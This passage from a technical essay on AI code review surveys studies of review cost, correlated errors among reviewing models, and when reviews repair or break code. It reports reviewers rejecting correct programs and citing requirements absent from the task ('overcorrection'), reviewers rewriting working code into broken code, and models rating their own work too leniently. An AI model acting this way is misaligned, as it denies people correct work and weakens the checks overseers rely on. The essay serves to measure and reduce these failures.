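| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (Copilot) | – |
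| Zhong, Noei and colleagues | The suggested code is in the merged version | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* | Developers address the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60% |

These rates make it hard to believe that less than 1% of a typical reviewer's comments are wrong, though none of them measures precision. In the studies that compare agents with people on the same measure, developers act on people's comments about three times as often or more. Part of this gap may exist because ignoring a colleague is harder than ignoring a program. Most of the comments come from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmarks suggest that reviewers have improved a great deal since then.

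### What a review costs

The monthly cost of review depends on how often it runs as well as on the system. If the booking team opens 200 pull requests a month and each needs 2.7 reviews, as at Cloudflare, it would pay about $640 at Cloudflare's average price. At $20 a review, Anthropic's product would cost $4,000 if it ran once per pull request and $10,800 if it ran on each of the 2.7 versions. An outside team would probably pay somewhat more than Cloudflare does for the same design, because Cloudflare runs the model for documentation, AGENTS.md and release reviews on its own service and counts it as free.

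Developers' time can cost more than the model. In the base-rate example, 1,000 changes produced 90 false alarms, which would take developers 15 hours to dismiss at ten minutes each.

The benefit of paying for several agents is also unclear. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol by letting one agent split the review among others, which more than tripled the cost. Detection rose from 49.0% to 55.0% for bugs that people had missed, but fell from 65.6% to 61.9% for bugs that people had caught. Telling a single agent to report more findings and rank them by severity raised these rates to 54.0% and 71.3%, at slightly less than the cost of the original single-agent review. The same instruction made almost no difference for Opus 5, which already reported more findings than the other models. Permanent specialists with their own instructions, as in Cloudflare's system, may do better than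 these improvised teams, but the experiment did not test them.

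## What makes a reviewer independent of the writer

When a reviewer misses too many defects, the obvious remedy is to add another one. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper which holds that agents supersede human inspection, recommends running several independent reviewing agents, possibly with different models and prompts, and requiring all of them to agree before sign-off. The case for a second reviewer has two premises and a conclusion:

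1. Each reviewer misses some defects.
2. The misses of one reviewer are unrelated to the misses of the other.
3. So the chance that both miss a defect is the product of their two miss rates.

The reviewer in the earlier base-rate example misses 40% of defects. If a second reviewer also misses 40%, and its misses are independent of the first's, both will miss 40% × 40% = 16% of defects. Together they catch 84%, compared with 60% for one reviewer. Five such reviewers would miss about 1%.

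Nobody disputes the first premise, since even the best model in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues missed about a third of the bugs that people had missed. The second premise is the doubtful one. (Even if it holds, the extra reviewer has a price. Two reviewers that each flag 10% of sound changes, again independently, will flag 19% between them. In the example with 1,000 changes, 84 of 255 flags would then be right, or 33%, down from 40% with one reviewer.)

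### The covariance term

The correct formula has one more term:

```
P(both miss) = mA × mB + covariance
```

Here *mA* and *mB* are the two miss rates. The covariance is positive if the two reviewers tend to miss the same defects, and zero if there is no such pattern.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the chance of two detection methods both missing a fault is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which arises because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose that half of all faults are easy and a reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and it misses 70%. Its overall miss rate is 40%. If all faults were equally hard to find, two such reviewers would both miss 16% of them. Instead, they both miss 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, which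 averages 25%. The covariance is the difference, 0.09, and the pair catches 75 faults in 100 instead of 84.

The two reviewers in this example never communicate, and on any given defect one reviewer's result does not affect the other's, but they are not independent across defects. A defect that the first reviewer misses is probably a hard one, so the second reviewer has a 62.5% chance of missing it, rather than 40%.

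Littlewood and colleagues prove that when the same procedure is applied twice, the share of faults missed both times is never lower than the product of the two miss rates, and equals it only if every fault is equally hard to find. Two different procedures can do better. If one reviewer misses 10% of logic errors and 70% of security errors, and the other does the reverse, together they miss only 7% of each kind. The best partner for a reviewer is therefore one that catches the faults it tends to miss, rather than one whose misses are merely unrelated to its own.

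A defect gets through when the writer makes it and the reviewer misses it. Suppose the agent on the booking site reads "at least seven days" in the refund policy as "more than seven days". A reviewer that reads the policy the same way will find nothing wrong with the code. A team therefore needs to know how often the reviewer misses mistakes made by the team's own agent, and a benchmark of bugs from other projects may understate that rate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) makes this point about any test of a verifier.

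### Why more reviewers help less and less

Han calculated what happens when an answer must pass several reviewers that share weaknesses. In one illustrative case, half of the answers are wrong before review. Each reviewer accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Reviewers | Accepted answers that are wrong, if misses are unrelated | Accepted answers that are wrong, with the correlation |
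|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The product rule understates the failure rate by a factor of 1.6 with two reviewers and by a factor of 20 with five. Each additional reviewer sees only the errors that all the earlier ones missed, which are harder to catch.

If some errors fool every reviewer of a given kind, adding more reviewers of that kind can reduce the share of defective changes among those approved only so far. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective and 20 of those contain only such errors. Even if a hundred reviewers caught the other 80 and approved all 900 sound changes, they would also approve these 20, so 2.2% of approved changes would be defective. Real reviewers also reject some sound changes, and Han shows that under some conditions adding reviewers eventually makes the approved set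 worse.

All of this is theory. How much it matters depends on how strongly the errors of actual models are correlated.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers met the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides each output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers from two universities each implement the same specification for a missile-defence program, then ran the versions on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

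In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test. At least two of these failed at once on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

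Ron and colleagues also tried voting with every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which they take as strong evidence for the method. But one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48, and any two programs that give the right answer outvote it. Without that program, the average for a single version is about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 times, and the figures suggest that nearly all the failures left after voting come from the shared mistake. Voting therefore worked well against an occasional bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs shared.

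Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a larger study, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance. Voting among three or five solutions gave 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the solutions came from one model. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. The models were mostly small or old, but the results suggest that teams are unlikely to get independence by giving one model several personas.

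### Models that make the same mistakes

These experiments concern writing code, but there is similar evidence from other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because question writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, and people tend to choose those too.

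Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, but so were accurate models from different companies. When some models graded others without an answer key, they overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A code reviewer likewise approves a mistake when it shares the misreading that led the writer to make it.

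Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
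```

Goel and colleagues measured how similar models are with a score that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than unrelated ones would. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to each other, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. All nine judges they tested also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. Goel and colleagues do not claim that similarity causes the higher marks, and all their similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests.

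This trend is less worrying for code review than it may seem, because stronger models also miss fewer defects. If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 23% of defects get past both. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.6, 6.4% get past both. The stronger pair misses far fewer defects, although adding the second reviewer reduces misses by a smaller proportion.

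A 2026 follow-up puts a number on how little a panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

The panel of *k* = 9 judges, with an average error correlation *r* of 0.39, was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On one dataset the panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%, and on two others the best member was clearly more accurate than the panel. Differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

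Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since a third of the items were those the annotators disagreed on most. A merge gate can also let any reviewer raise a defect instead of taking a majority vote, so that one good finding counts even when the other reviewers miss it. The result therefore applies more to panels that vote on whether to approve than to reviewers that pool their findings. Still, correlations of this size have also been found in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

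### Five kinds of separation

A team can separate a reviewer from the writer in several ways to make the two less correlated, and people often call all of them "independence". *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence and adds a restriction on information as a fifth.

| Kind of separation | What it removes | What the writer and reviewer can still share |
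|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The conversation that produced the code | The model and the team's instruction file |
| Single pass | Memory of earlier reviews of the same work | The model and the instruction file |
| No subordinate role | A reason to defer to the writer | The model and the instruction file |
| Different model | The writer's weights (the numbers that training sets) | Much of the public training data, and the instruction file |
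| Restricted information | The original request | The model and its habits |

A product can have some of these without the others. Cloudflare's reviewers, for example, work in their own sessions, but a re-review is not a single pass, because the coordinator starts from its earlier findings.

None of the five removes a mistake in material that both the writer and the reviewer read. If a stale instruction file lists the wrong version of a library, a writer and a reviewer from different companies can both follow it. Withholding the request can also keep the reviewer from catching errors. A reviewer that has never seen the refund policy can't be misled by the writer's summary of it, but it also can't know that `>` should be `>=`.

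### Song's experiment

Song tested these kinds of separation on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained one planted error of each of five types, ranging from false statements to missing functions, for a total of 150 errors.

Opus was the reviewer in four of the ten review conditions: in the original session, in a second pass in that session, as a sub-agent that also saw the request, and in a fresh session with only the finished work. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the work with and without the original request. Each condition covered every piece three times, for 900 sessions in total. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and Song scored each condition by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

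The fresh session did little by itself. Opus scored 28.6% there and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that is not statistically significant. It also found mostly the same errors. The fresh and original sessions shared 60% of the errors that either had found, about as much as two runs of the same condition did. (Whether a model is kinder to code that the conversation presents as its own is a question for a later section.)

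A second pass in the same session scored 21.7%, the only result significantly different from the fresh session. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which directed Opus toward parts it had not mentioned before and so away from the errors it had already found. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from some of the same data, that a second review by the same model is better done in a fresh session.

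There is less evidence on roles. The sub-agent scored 23.8%, which was not significantly different from the fresh session's score. In a pilot for another of Song's studies, a worker, a verifier and a director reviewed in turn, and the later reviewers, who could read the earlier conclusions, agreed with them. Withholding the request changed the other three models' scores by −0.2 to +3.0 points, and the pattern depends on how Song counts failed sessions.

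Using a different model as the reviewer did not significantly improve a single review either. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored 24.0% with the request, which was lower than Opus's score when it reviewed its own work in the original session.

The difference appeared when Song combined two reviews and counted the errors that at least one had found. All the reviewers in this comparison saw only the finished work.

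| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, on the 29 pieces without a failed session | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus 4.6 once and GPT-5.4 once, on the same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair beat two reviews by Opus (adjusted *p* = .006). Its lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was 4.1 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so that lead could be due to chance. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. The mixed pair's advantage over Opus may therefore come more from adding a stronger reviewer than from adding a different model. Song says the experiment can't separate these two effects.

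### The product rule on real numbers

Song's counts let us check the second premise directly. The Opus review found 56 errors, the GPT-5.4 review found 64, and 35 appeared in both.

```
Opus missed                 94 of 150 = 62.7%
GPT-5.4 missed              86 of 150 = 57.3%
both miss, if unrelated     62.7% × 57.3% = 35.9%  (54 errors)
both missed, in fact        65 of 150 = 43.3%
covariance                  0.433 − 0.359 = 0.074
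```

Together, the two reviews found 56.7% of the errors and missed 65. They would have found about 64% if their misses had been unrelated. The correlation between the misses works out to about 0.31, close to the value in Han's illustration, even though the reviewers came from different companies. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two more errors, which raised the total to 58.0%.

Assuming independence does more harm when a team uses it to estimate how many defects remain. In real work nobody knows the total, but a team can estimate it from the overlap between two searches, a standard method that biologists use to count animals. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. A team that trusted this estimate would conclude that the reviewers had missed about 17 errors, when they had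 missed 65. When two reviewers are good at finding the same kinds of error, the large overlap makes their coverage look almost complete.

### How far the result carries

Song, the study's only author, discloses its weaknesses in unusual detail. Nobody checked by hand whether the matching program credited the right findings, and a finding with the right line number could count even if it described a different problem. The study was conducted in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the run behind the main comparison were in English. Because the matching program looks for shared Korean keywords, it may have given Opus too little credit, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

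The three Opus reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses one of the more favourable combinations. Across the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair beat the best Opus pair, although the pairs reuse the same few reviews. When Song made a similar comparison with published error-detection results from 2024, the mixed pair gained only 0.5 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

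Two further limits seem more important for a software team. First, only a third of the material was code, and GPT-5.4's advantage came from the documents. On code, the fresh Opus session had the highest F1 of the conditions that Song reports by category, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. Second, the errors were planted, and according to Song's logs, Opus planted them in separate sessions. Opus could make these mistakes on purpose, whereas a shared blind spot consists of mistakes that the writer doesn't recognise as mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how far two reviewers overlap, but provides little evidence on whether a reviewer from another company is better at catching mistakes the writer made unknowingly.

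Other work on code review suggests that models notice different things. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of review comments that annotators had confirmed as valid, reports that three models agreed on only 11 comments, while a single model found a large share of the rest. But overlap can also be low because each model finds few of the defects. If two unrelated reviewers each find 20% of defects, only about 11% of the defects found by either will be found by both, and 64% of all defects will be missed.

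### Choosing a second check

On this evidence, reviewing skill matters most in a second reviewer, followed by whether it comes from a different developer. A model's size or price is only a rough guide to its reviewing skill. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at code review. The next section covers which of two models should write and which should review.

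After that, another kind of evidence probably helps more than another model. Han recommends changing the source of evidence as well as the model family, and the result on negative covariance explains why. A test that runs the refund code with exactly seven days to go will catch the wrong comparison, however many models have misread it. But someone other than the writing agent must write the test. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which model-written test suites mirrored the error patterns of the model that wrote the code.

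A team can also measure the covariance by running both reviewers on a sample of its own agent's past changes with confirmed defects, then counting how many defects each reviewer misses and how many both miss. If each reviewer misses 40% of the sample and both miss 35%, the second catches only five defects in 100 that the first does not, and the team would probably do better to spend the money on tests. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that shared failures on easy cases are especially strong evidence of dependence, because two unrelated reviewers can both fail on a hard case.

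## When a review repairs code and when it breaks it

After a reviewer reports a defect, someone has to change the code. In some pipelines the reviewing model does this itself, and in others the writing agent does it in response to comments. Either can replace working code with broken code. Suppose the agent on the booking site wrote `refund` correctly with `>=`, but the reviewer misreads the policy and introduces a bug by changing it to `>`.

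A review fixes a draft if the draft failed before the review and passes after it, and causes a regression if the draft passed before and fails after. The draft has to be judged by the same standard both times, and researchers usually use a set of hidden tests.

### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct before review, *f* the share of failing drafts that the review fixes, and *b* the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Then

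```
correct after review = p − p × b + (1 − p) × f
change               = (1 − p) × f − p × b
```

Review therefore helps only if *f*(1 − *p*) is greater than *bp*, or equivalently if *f* is greater than *b* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The better the writer, the harder this condition is to meet. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that the multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3 when 75% of drafts are correct and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a review that breaks more than one correct draft in 19 does net harm even if it fixes every failing one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts when a review fixes 60% of failing drafts and breaks 5% of correct ones (illustrative numbers):

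| Correct before review | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 25 | +275 |
| 70% | 180 | 35 | +145 |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 96% | 24 | 48 | −24 |

The real decline is probably steeper, because *f* falls as *p* rises. A strong writer's remaining failures tend to be hard, and the reviewer is also more likely to miss them.

Researchers have to compare each answer before and after a review to measure *f* and *b*, because overall pass rates don't give enough information. In an experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. The review could have fixed none of the nine wrong answers and broken 8 correct ones, fixed all nine and broken 17, or had a result in between.

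### Claude and Codex in both roles

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for code, using 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, all published after the models' training cutoffs. The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Each model wrote solutions alone, reviewed its own drafts, and reviewed the other's drafts, making six conditions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which hidden tests then checked.

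| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 (89.7%) |
| Codex | Codex | 83 (71.6%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude | Codex | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 (82.8%) |

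When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, it broke 6.0% of the 83 that had passed. To increase the number of passing drafts, it had to fix more than 15% of the 33 that had failed, and it fixed 79%. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 of the 106 that had passed, or 12.3%. Only 10 had failed, so even fixing all of them would not have made up for the 13 it broke.

Part of the difference comes from how often each writer's drafts passed before review. On its own drafts, Codex fixed 64% of the failures and broke 7.2% of the successes. At those rates, it would have fixed about six of Claude's failed drafts and broken about eight of the successful ones, a net loss of one or two tasks. Claude's high pass rate was therefore enough to remove the benefit of a Codex review. The rest of the ten-task loss occurred because Codex did worse on Claude's drafts than on its own. How much worse is uncertain,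 because it fixed three of only ten failures, which is compatible with a true fix rate from about 7% to 65%.

After correction for multiple comparisons, Codex's drafts showed statistically significant gains with both reviewers (adjusted *p* = .001 and .022). The loss when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts was narrowly significant (.046). The two mixed orderings, with 104 and 96 passes, did not differ significantly from each other (.144). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that Claude's review improves Codex's drafts, but it doesn't establish that one mixed ordering is better than the other.

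Neither ordering looks attractive on these problems if a team can choose which model writes the code. Claude alone passed 106 tasks at $0.23 each, while Codex with a Claude review passed 104 at $0.44 each.

### How the reviewers broke working code

Each reviewer in this experiment returned a whole program instead of comments, so every review could rewrite the draft. In one case, Codex replaced Claude's working solution, which kept numbers in a sorted list, with a different design that failed the tests. In another, Codex deleted a check that its own draft needed for an edge case. Claude broke one of its own solutions by changing how the code handled a boundary.

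Some successful reviews made smaller changes. Codex repaired one of its drafts by restoring some deleted values and leaving the rest alone. One fix by Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program. That counts as a fix in the table, but many harnesses would have handled the marks without a reviewer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of self-correction in small open models, warns that format repairs can look like real corrections.

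Xiang and colleagues suspect that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure, whereas Claude tends to keep the writer's design and repair one part. This is only a guess, because they did not count rewrites. Their example of Claude's style is the repair with the restored values, but their table attributes that repair to Codex.

They also suggest that the reviewer should first decide whether to change the code. The break rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer changes, multiplied by the share of those changes that break the code. A reviewer that wrongly sees defects in correct code raises the first share.

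### Overcorrection

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, call this tendency overcorrection. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Five models judged whether each program met the task description, without running it. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

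The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

On MBPP, the models rejected between 35% and 75% of correct programs even with the shortest prompt. The longest prompt led to more wrongful rejections than the shortest in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Asking for an explanation alone increased wrongful rejections in eight combinations and decreased them in six.

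The longer prompts reduced the number of buggy programs that some models accepted, but they also led those models to reject many more correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48%, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that showed the error. In 14% it cited a requirement that was not in the description, in 13% it claimed a boundary error, and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would probably not have helped much. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can have several valid readings and the benchmark's program follows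 only one.

Explanations didn't make the verdicts more accurate, probably in part because the prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the order directly, using code that describes computer hardware. For three models that had answered with little reasoning, moving the explanation ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. An instruction to trace the logic step by step lowered accuracy by about 1 point when the verdict still came first, but combining that instruction with the new order raised it by 11 to 16 points. In 15 responses with the verdict first, the model's subsequent reasoning reached the opposite conclusion.

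The order doesn't explain why asking for a fix made the models reject more code. The request may imply that there is something to correct, but Jin and Chen did not test this explanation separately.

### Whether newer reviewers overcorrect

The models that Jin and Chen tested are now old. In Mahmud's benchmark, 12 models reviewed 114 pairs of hardware modules, each pair containing one correct module and one buggy one, and judged every module separately. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. But the share of correct modules rejected varied widely by model, from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, so the best recent models hardly overcorrected on these small modules.

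On larger software changes, reviewers can make the opposite error and accept wrong code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to the web framework Django that had all passed a benchmark's tests. The reviewers could run code, and the prompt told them to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Opus 5.5 rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes at every effort setting, but it accepted 37 of the 55 wrong ones at low effort and 25 at high effort.

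Some of these acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. The study also differs from Jin and Chen's in its models, tools, instructions and code, so nobody can tell which difference reduced the overcorrection. A team that adjusts its reviewer's instructions needs to measure how often the reviewer accepts wrong changes and how often it rejects correct ones.

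### Testing the proposed fix

Jin and Chen propose a remedy that treats the reviewer's fix as a claim to be tested. When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, a filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. The result depends on which version passes:

| Original | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
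| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the fix would have broken it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection, because the defect was real |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice |

With the longest prompt, the filter reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of buggy programs accepted never rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

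These figures overstate what a team could expect, because the filter used the same tests that define a correct program in the benchmarks. A change that reaches a merge reviewer has usually passed the team's tests already. A filter that relied only on those tests would override the reviewer on every defect the tests don't cover, which are the defects the team needs a reviewer to catch.

The extra tests are therefore the more useful part. If the reviewer wants `refund` to use `>=` where the agent wrote `>`, a test with exactly seven days to go gives a full refund in one version and half in the other. A person can then read the policy to see which is correct. If neither the reviewer nor a program can find an input for which the two versions differ, there is little reason to make the change.

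*CIVER* (Song and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar idea to check review findings on whole projects. It makes targeted repairs to separate real defects from false alarms, and it identified 77% of the real defects on its benchmark.

### Choosing who reviews

A stronger reviewer helps most when the writer leaves many failures. Claude fixed more of Codex's failing drafts than Codex did and broke about as many passing ones. Codex still gained 15 tasks by reviewing its own drafts, so a reviewer can be useful without being stronger than the writer. The reviewer's strength matters more when the writer is already good, because then even a low break rate can cancel the gains. If the only available reviewer is weaker than the writer, the safest option is to keep it from editing the code.

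Strength here means measured skill at review, not size. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review code changes written by GPT-5.4, and found that better evidence improved reviews more reliably than greater size did. Five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer correct changes when they had results from the benchmark's official tests than when they had only an organised summary of the change. A team has no such tests for new work. With automatically generated checks instead, the reviewing system caught about three-quarters of the defects but still rejected about two-thirds of the acceptable changes.

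### Comments before rewrites

Asking for comments first separates the decision to intervene from the edit. *The Calibration Floor* gives the formula for a process with such a decision step:

```
change = (1 − p) × (share of failing drafts revised) × (share of those repaired)
         − p × (share of correct drafts revised) × (share of those damaged)
```

If 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, and revision fixes 40% of failing drafts but breaks 8% of correct ones, revising every draft produces 40 fixes and 72 regressions, a net loss of 32. If a reviewer instead sends only 70% of the failing drafts and 15% of the correct ones for revision, the same rates produce 28 fixes and about 11 regressions, a net gain of about 17. Revision becomes useful because the reviewer leaves most of the correct drafts alone. With the other rates unchanged, an overcorrecting reviewer that sent back 60% of the correct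 drafts would cause about 43 regressions, for a net loss of about 15.

Review comments can still lead the writing agent to break working code if it acts on all of them. In an experiment by Reitich, the small model Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its program, but 100 when it also saw material on the task from another model. That material was not a review, and larger models may be less easily misled, but the result shows that input from a second model can make a model break more working programs.

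Limiting what a reviewer may ask for seems to help. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), which describes how models rewrote Python libraries, reports that unrestricted review repeatedly caused regressions. Reviewers suggested unrequested changes in behaviour, and the agents made them. The developers then finalized the specification in advance and allowed only findings tied to one of its clauses or to code quality. Findings fell from 19–34 per module to 4 or 5, and a 5.5-point loss of compatibility with the original libraries disappeared. The counts come from calibration runs during development, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Jin and Chen similarly suggest that a reviewer should cite the requirement the code violates and give an input that demonstrates the failure. For `refund`, the reviewer would quote "at least seven days" and point out that `refund(100, 7)` returns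 50.

### Tests after every edit

If a reviewer edits the code after CI has passed, the CI result doesn't cover the edited version. The pipeline should therefore keep the earlier draft and rerun the tests after every edit, whether by the reviewer or by the writer in response. If the new version fails a test that the draft passed, the pipeline can restore the draft. The reviewer must not be able to change those tests, for the same reasons that apply to the writer.

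How much this helps depends on how many regressions the tests catch. Codex's review of Claude's drafts produced 3 fixes and 13 regressions, so the tests would have had to catch at least 11 of the regressions for a net gain.

Test results can also determine when an agent revises its code. If only failing work goes back for repair, the agent has no reason to rewrite a draft that already passes every test. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this on chains of 20 successive requests, in which an agent builds each feature on the code it wrote for the earlier ones. When the agent was told after each failed request that verification had failed and was allowed one repair, the average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. But the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose by 3 to 9 points, because a repair to one feature can damage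 another. Tests run after a repair therefore need to cover the earlier features as well as the one that failed.

The agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their failures when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed.

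## Reviewers that favour their own work

When Xiang and colleagues had Codex review its own drafts, the reviews fixed more programs than they broke. Using one model as both writer and reviewer is also convenient. The usual objection is that a model will judge its own code too leniently. Several effects could cause this leniency, and a remedy for one may not work on another.

### Four effects that look alike

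Suppose two models have each written a version of `refund`, and one of them then judges the code.

- Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own output from someone else's. The model has it if it sees both versions without names and can reliably pick out its own.
- Self-preference is a tendency to choose one's own output more often than its quality warrants. If both versions pass every test, and the model picks its own in 75 of 100 such comparisons while outside judges pick it in 60, the excess is self-preference.
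- Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate the same work higher when the conversation presents it as one's own. The model might give its function 8 out of 10 right after writing it, but 5 when a user pastes the same function into a new session.
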